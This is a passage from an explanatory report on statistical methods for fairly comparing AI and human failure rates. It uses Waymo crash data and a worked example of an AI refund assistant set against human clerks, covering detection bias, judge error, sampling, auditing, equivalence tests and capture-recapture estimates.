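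Analysts have also raised the concern that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). This limits the conclusion to such roads, but it doesn't undermine the comparison there, because the human figures come from the same cities. Quartz overstates the similarity when it describes the human drivers as travelling "identical routes", because Waymo's benchmark is an average for each area, weighted by how much its cars drive there.

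A more serious limitation is that fatal crashes are rare. There were no deaths in the 50 million miles that the IIHS team studied. At the human rate in the same data, we would expect about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 33% chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is about six. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries. The 95% reduction in that combined category comes from about three crashes where 58 were expected. That is strong evidence about serious injuries, but much weaker evidence about deaths alone.

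Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, raise the broader objection that regulators collect crash reports to monitor companies and find defects, and that these reports can't support a comparison unless someone first matches the events, the exposure and the driving conditions. The IIHS study answers much of this objection by doing that matching openly.

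Lin and colleagues also warn that the company with the best data has an interest in the result. Waymo publishes a list of the crashes it counted, which researchers can check against the federal records, but its mileage is harder to verify. The difference in the IIHS study would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its miles more than threefold. An error that large is implausible, though a smaller one could change the results for a single city.

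This calculation isn't possible for other companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that researchers can't work out meaningful crash rates or compare one company with another without the companies' mileage. The IIHS team also can't keep reading every report by hand as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless miles from supervised ones, and to grade injuries on the same scale police use.

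## Statistical methods for a fair comparison

Waymo's crash rate came out above or below the human rate depending on which crashes the researchers counted. Most comparisons between AI and people have several such problems at once, and an identity helps to separate them:

expected recorded failures = exposure × failure rate × chance of detection × chance of recording.

Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant and a team of clerks who answer customers' questions about refunds. One question in ten is tricky. Both sides get 1% of ordinary questions and 11% of tricky ones wrong, so both have a true failure rate of 2%. The other terms differ:

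| | AI | Clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a month | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| True failure rate | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that someone detects a failure | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that someone records a detected failure | 40% | 10% |
| Expected recorded failures | 400 | 2 |

The log contains 200 times as many failures for the AI as for humans. The AI gave 20 times as many answers, so its recorded failure rate is ten times as high (0.4% against 0.04%). Differences in detection account for a factor of 2.5 in that gap, and differences in recording account for the remaining factor of 4.

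The identity assumes that every recorded failure is real, but judges also make mistakes. If a judge flags a share s of the wrong answers and a share f of the correct ones, and the true failure rate is p, then

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p).

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems appear different. In their example, attacks succeed against both systems half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it records average success rates of 60% and 46%. They also cite a study in which automated judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models.

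False alarms matter even more when failures are rare. Suppose the clerks and the AI each get 2% of answers wrong. The shop's judge catches 90% of wrong answers from either side (s), but wrongly flags 1% of the clerks' correct answers and 3% of the AI's (f). It will flag 2.8% of the clerks' answers and 4.7% of the AI's. Rearranging the formula to p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f) recovers the true rate of 2% for both. Experts can estimate s and f by rechecking a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers, separately for each side.

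### Unequal selection of questions

The simplest way to correct a biased set of questions is to draw a new one at random. If the shop draws 1,000 of the month's questions at random and gives them to both sides, each should get about 20 wrong.

When a new sample is too expensive, an evaluator may be able to reweight the old one. Suppose a tester started with 10,000 questions and gave each tricky question a 50% chance of entering the test and each ordinary one a 10% chance. The test will have about 500 tricky questions and 900 ordinary ones. The AI should get 55 of the tricky questions and 9 of the ordinary ones wrong, a failure rate of 4.6%. Clerks who answered a random sample had a failure rate of 2%, so the AI looks more than twice as bad.

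Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each failure by its question's chance of selection:

estimated rate = (55 / 0.5 + 9 / 0.1) / 10,000 = 2%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Each ordinary failure now counts as ten, so three more by chance would raise the estimate by 0.3 percentage points.

Weighting is impossible when some questions had no chance of being selected, because no question in the sample can represent them. If the tester had used only tricky questions, which make up 10% of all questions, the AI's measured failure rate would be 11%. Its rate on all questions could then be anywhere from 1.1%, if it never failed an ordinary question, to 91.1%, if it failed every one.

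Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, likewise argues that if a safety test could hardly ever include the inputs that cause harm, a perfect score can't establish an upper limit on how often harm will occur in use. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular safety tests were more than three times as similar to each other as to real users' queries. Kaur compared the prompts only with ordinary use, so they may still resemble real attacks.

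Adversarial filtering also gives some questions no chance of being included in the test set. Suppose the tester asks the AI all 10,000 questions once and keeps the 200 it gets wrong. The AI's failure rate on this set is 100%, while the clerks' is about 6.5%. If the AI answered the 200 questions again, regression to the mean would bring its rate down to about 6.5% as well. The rates would match only because the clerks find the same questions hard. If some questions were harder for the AI than for the clerks, the set would contain too many of them, and the AI would still look worse than the clerks on a retest.

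### Unequal search

To compare two sides that testers have searched to different extents, an evaluator can plot the chance of finding a failure against the number of attempts. In the shop, the curves for the AI and the clerks are identical if the tester uses the same method on both:

| Questions asked | Chance of a failure, random questions | Chance of a failure, tricky questions only |
|---|---|---|
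| 5 | 10% | 44% |
| 20 | 33% | 90% |
| 100 | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If an AI and a group of clerks make errors equally often, a tester who asks the AI 500 random questions and the clerks 20 will almost certainly catch the AI in an error, but has only a 33% chance of catching the clerks. At 20 questions each, the chances are equal. But if the tester has learned to ask the AI only tricky questions, the chances at 20 each become 90% for the AI and 33% for the clerks. A fair comparison therefore requires the same number of questions for each side, and the same time and feedback to develop them.

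Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison of this kind in research on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. One study reported that a new method succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. But the new method had 392 tries at each request, while the older one had one. If each try has a 1% chance of working, 392 independent tries will succeed at least once 98% of the time.

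They also gave Llama 2 7B each plain request 50 times, with its answers set to vary a lot. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, which used a different judge, the best of 17 special methods had succeeded with 88%.

Repeated tries at the same question can produce different curves even when the average failure rates are equal. Suppose the AI fails the same 2% of questions every time and no others, while the clerks have a 2% chance of failing any question on each try. After 50 tries at every question, the AI will have failed 2% of them at least once and the clerks about 64%. These curves show how failures are spread across questions, so an evaluator who wants the average rate should use a new question for each try.

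The human score may also be based on extra attempts. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, at least two experts try each task with the same computing and time limits, and the best result becomes the human baseline. If the shop counted a question as failed only when two clerks both got it wrong, the clerks' failure rate would fall from 2% to about 0.13%. A matched AI score would also take the better of two attempts.

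People get tired, so a long human curve has to combine short sessions from many people, and it describes the group rather than any one person. For models, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* presents a method for extending the curve beyond the tested budget by extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries. Its forecast for the riskiest query in a larger set was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, so it can't predict what an attacker who changes methods will find.

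### Tests that stay valid during a search

A good auditor looks at each result before choosing the next question and stops when the evidence seems strong enough. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when used this way. If someone keeps checking the p-value and stops once it falls below 0.05, they will eventually conclude, wrongly, that a system with no fault has one.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a test that allows both. The evaluator first defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that is common enough to matter and on which the system scores below a set threshold. The audit then tests two hypotheses:

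- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find one within a budget of m questions and keep choosing groups that score below the threshold.

The audit treats the search as a series of bets. Suppose the shop requires at least 95% accuracy on any group that makes up 5% or more of its questions. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, in each round:

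1. chooses a group of questions to bet against, using everything learned so far;
2. draws a question from that group at random and scores the answer;
3. multiplies the money by 0.11/0.05 = 2.2 if the answer is wrong, or by 0.89/0.95 ≈ 0.94 if it is right; and
4. stops and reports a failure mode if the money has reached 20.

These multipliers suit an auditor who suspects a failure rate of 11%. If the group's true failure rate is 5%, the money stays the same on average, because 0.05 × 2.2 + 0.95 × 0.94 is about 1. If the rate is lower, the money shrinks on average. When the model's hypothesis is true, no choice of groups or stopping time can make the money grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. For an error rate of α, the auditor stops at 1/α.

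The AI and the clerks each get 11% of tricky questions wrong, so both have a failure mode. An auditor who bets from the start that tricky questions will produce errors will need around 105 of them to grow the stake to 20 times its initial value. The same audit is equally likely to detect the failure mode in the AI or the clerks, but auditing only the AI provides no evidence about the clerks.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can be useful before question m, because the auditor might still find something. From question m on, a second pot of money grows when answers are better than the threshold requires. If it reaches 20, the system passes. At most one of the hypotheses can be true, so the chance of wrongly rejecting either is still no more than 5%.

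A pass means only that the auditor didn't find a problem. It would show that the model has no failure mode only if the auditor's strategy were certain to find any failure mode eventually and the budget were large enough. In simulated tests on GPQA questions, auditors with weak, fixed strategies often passed a model that had a failure mode. An auditor who knew where to look needed as few as 15 to 25 questions to find it.

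The researchers also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from medical notes. Its agreement with human annotators was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% by category. The auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the ones with low agreement.

The method deliberately seeks out hard cases, so it can give a verdict but can't measure an average failure rate. It also requires random draws within each group, because an auditor who writes new questions learns only about the kind of questions they tend to write.

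### Variation between people, questions and runs

Even with a fair sample, the margin of error can be badly wrong if the analyst treats every answer as independent. Some people are more careful than others, some questions are harder, and answers from one session may share a cause, such as fatigue. A logistic model can separate these influences:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + β × AI + person + item + run.

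Here p is the chance that an answer is wrong, AI is 1 for the AI's answers and 0 for people's, and β measures the difference between the AI and people. The last three terms let that chance vary by person, question and session.

Suppose the clerks average a 2% error rate because one in five gets 8% of answers wrong and the rest get 0.5% wrong. If 20 clerks answer 50 questions each, their 1,000 answers give less information than one answer from each of 1,000 clerks. Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. Here ρ is about 0.046 and the design effect is 3.25, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 308 independent ones. The 95% margin of error is 1.6 percentage points, not the 0.9 points calculated by ignoring the differences between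 clerks.

The narrower margin can produce a false difference. About 7% of groups of 20 clerks would have at most one careless member. A group with one careless clerk would make about nine errors in 1,000 answers, and the usual calculation would put the clerks' failure rate between 0.3% and 1.5%. The AI's 2% would look significantly worse. The wider margin includes 2%, but it is hard to estimate from such a group because having too few careless clerks also makes clerks seem more alike than they are.

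The β term can mislead because it compares the AI with a typical clerk, who does better than the average because a few careless clerks make most of the errors. In the shop, the model would put the AI's odds of failure at roughly 2.3 times a typical clerk's, although the average failure rates are equal. To compare the averages, the analyst has to use the model to predict each clerk's failure rate and then average the predictions.

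Questions can also be related to each other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the usual one. Repeating the same questions helps less than adding new ones. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly across questions, running each question a second time reduces the variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

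Giving both sides the same questions can make the comparison more precise, because the analyst can then study the difference on each question. If the two sides' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. In the shop, it would reduce the variance by only about 5%, because failures are rare and mostly fall on different questions.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend mixed models, such as the one above. According to *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published their work, they distinguish accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error, so two AI models can differ significantly on the test but not on the wider set.

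The mixed model also shows patterns that can't be seen in an average. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. But their scores on the table problems varied less between runs of the same problem, and more from problem to problem, than their scores on the logic problems.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies a similar model to AI and human reviews of scientific papers. The model includes an effect for each paper, so that a badly flawed manuscript doesn't count as many independent chances to find a fault. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer, but were less often factually correct.

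An analyst also has to decide what the results should apply to. Twenty clerks can represent a larger group of clerks, but 1,000 runs of one AI describe only that AI. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that the correlation between a model's runs reflects randomness in its answers, not differences between members of a population. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a reliability score for ratings by three models is 0.93 if the claim extends to other capable models and 0.98 if it covers only those three.

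Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### When nobody finds a failure

A test with no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which (1 − p)^n, the chance of no failures in n independent tries, is 5%. That rate is approximately

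p = 3 / n.

If the clerks answer 20 questions without a mistake, their failure rate could still be as high as about 15%. Clerks with a true failure rate of 2% would get all 20 right two thirds of the time, so a clean record over 20 questions doesn't show that they are better than the AI. They would need about 150 correct answers in a row to bring that upper limit down to 2%.

Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a safety test with 520 prompts. If a model gave no harmful answers, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers would be 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none in the test. Reducing that chance below 5% would take nearly 3,000 prompts.

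These calculations count independent trials. An expert who spends a day adjusting 100 prompts to break one model has run one trial, Kaur argues, because each prompt depends on the last. That trial can still be valuable if it would probably have exposed an unsafe model. Suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5.

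The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. In drug research, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* points out that hearing of no burglaries from 99% of a population is much stronger evidence than hearing of none from 10%.

There is a 14% chance that the clerks' log will have no entries for the month. If that happens, applying the rule of three to all 5,000 answers would give an upper bound of 0.06%, far below the clerks' true rate of 2%. But only one failure in 50 reaches the log, so an empty log is about as informative as finding no failures in 100 fully checked answers. The correct bound is therefore 3/100, or 3%, which is above the true rate.

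According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance uses the 3/n rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and advises against estimating frequencies from voluntary reports.

### Showing that two rates are close

A nonsignificant difference, such as the one between people and web agents in SusBench, doesn't show that two rates are equal. Researchers often assume that it does. *TASE* (2025), for example, measured human performance on 200 test items and took p-values above 0.05 as confirmation that the sample represented human performance on the full test. By that reasoning, a smaller and noisier sample would be more likely to count as representative.

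In an equivalence test, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The evaluator then runs two tests, one to rule out that the AI is worse than people by at least the margin, and another to rule out that it is better by at least the margin. If each test has a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

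Suppose the shop chooses a margin of one percentage point, and each side makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 independent answers. The observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval runs from −1.03 to +1.03 points, so the result doesn't establish equivalence. To have an 80% chance of establishing it, the shop would need about 3,400 independent answers from each side.

If clerks vary as much as those above and each gives 50 answers, the shop would need about 10,900 answers from roughly 220 clerks. If each gives only five, about 4,000 answers would be enough, but the shop would need 800 clerks.

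The evaluator should set the margin before seeing the data and relate it to the harm a failure causes. A margin of one percentage point would allow one side to fail 50% more often than the other when the base rate is 2%. For rare and serious failures, a limit on the ratio between the two failure rates is safer.

Bayesian methods offer another approach. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) uses them to estimate the range of plausible differences between people's responses to real and AI-generated faces. If nearly all of that range is close to zero, the result supports the claim that the responses differ little. Researchers still have to choose a margin that defines "close to zero."

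### Estimating failures that nobody listed

When the only evidence is a list of incidents, a second list can help estimate how many are missing. The two-list capture-recapture method comes from counting animals. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries, with m on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The shop's log contains 400 of the AI's 2,000 failures. Suppose the accounts department has a second list of 600 failures, based on refunds it had to correct. If being on one list doesn't affect a failure's chance of being on the other, about 120 will be on both. The estimated total is 400 × 600 / 120 = 2,000, which gives the correct failure rate of 2%.

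The method doesn't work for the clerks because their log has about two entries and the second list about 30, so the expected overlap is less than one entry. If one entry matches, the estimate is 60 failures instead of the true 100, and if none match, the formula divides by zero.

Viral failures cause a different problem because they are likely to be on every list. Suppose 100 of the AI's failures go viral and appear on both lists, while the rest are still listed independently. The lists are the same length as before, but the overlap rises from 120 to about 179. The estimate falls to about 1,340, a failure rate of 1.3%, which makes the AI look better than the clerks. Viral failures make the AI look worse in a bare count, but here they lead to an underestimate of unseen failures.

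If the evaluator can identify the viral cases, they can count them separately and apply the formula to the rest, which brings the estimate back to about 2,000. This is harder with real lists, such as those of invented court citations, because their compilers may copy from each other or read the same news reports. Even without copying, obvious errors are more likely than subtle ones to be on both lists.

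### When the recording rate is unknown

Often there is no second list and nobody knows what share of failures gets recorded. The evaluator can then calculate the failure rate under several plausible values:

| Chance that a failure is detected and recorded | AI's failure rate | Clerks' failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 4% |
| 2% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 1% | 0.1% |

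The AI and the clerks needn't be on the same row. If the chance of detecting a failure is plausibly between 10% and 40% for the AI and between 1% and 10% for the clerks, the AI's failure rate is between 1% and 4% and the clerks' is between 0.4% and 4%. Both ranges include the true 2%, but the AI's failure rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the clerks' rate to ten times it.

The clerks' range is based on only two recorded failures, so chance variation widens it much further, and their rate could be as high as 14%.

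The evaluator can also report the break-even point. The AI's recorded failure rate is ten times the clerks', so the true rates would be equal if the AI's failures were ten times as likely to be recorded as theirs. Readers can then judge whether a recording difference that large is believable.

### The order of steps

The methods work best in this order, because later steps can't repair some earlier mistakes:

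1. Define the failure, the population of questions and the group of people, and set any equivalence margin. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools.
2. Draw a fresh random sample of questions if possible. Otherwise, weight the existing ones by their chance of selection, or limit the claim to questions that had a chance of entering.
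3. Give both sides the same number of attempts and the same search effort. If the auditor will adapt the questions along the way, use an anytime-valid test and keep those results out of the average failure rate.
4. Have judges score all the answers without knowing who wrote them, then correct for the judges' error rates on each side.
5. Calculate the difference and its margin of error with a model that allows for people, questions and runs. If one side had no failures, report the upper bound. Claim that the rates are equivalent only if the interval lies within the margin from step 1.
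6. Use incident lists only when the earlier steps are impossible. Try capture-recapture if the lists are reasonably independent and overlap enough, and otherwise report bounds.
7. Publish the counts behind the rates. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how many people took part and how uncertain the human score is, which lets readers check whether the data can support the comparison.
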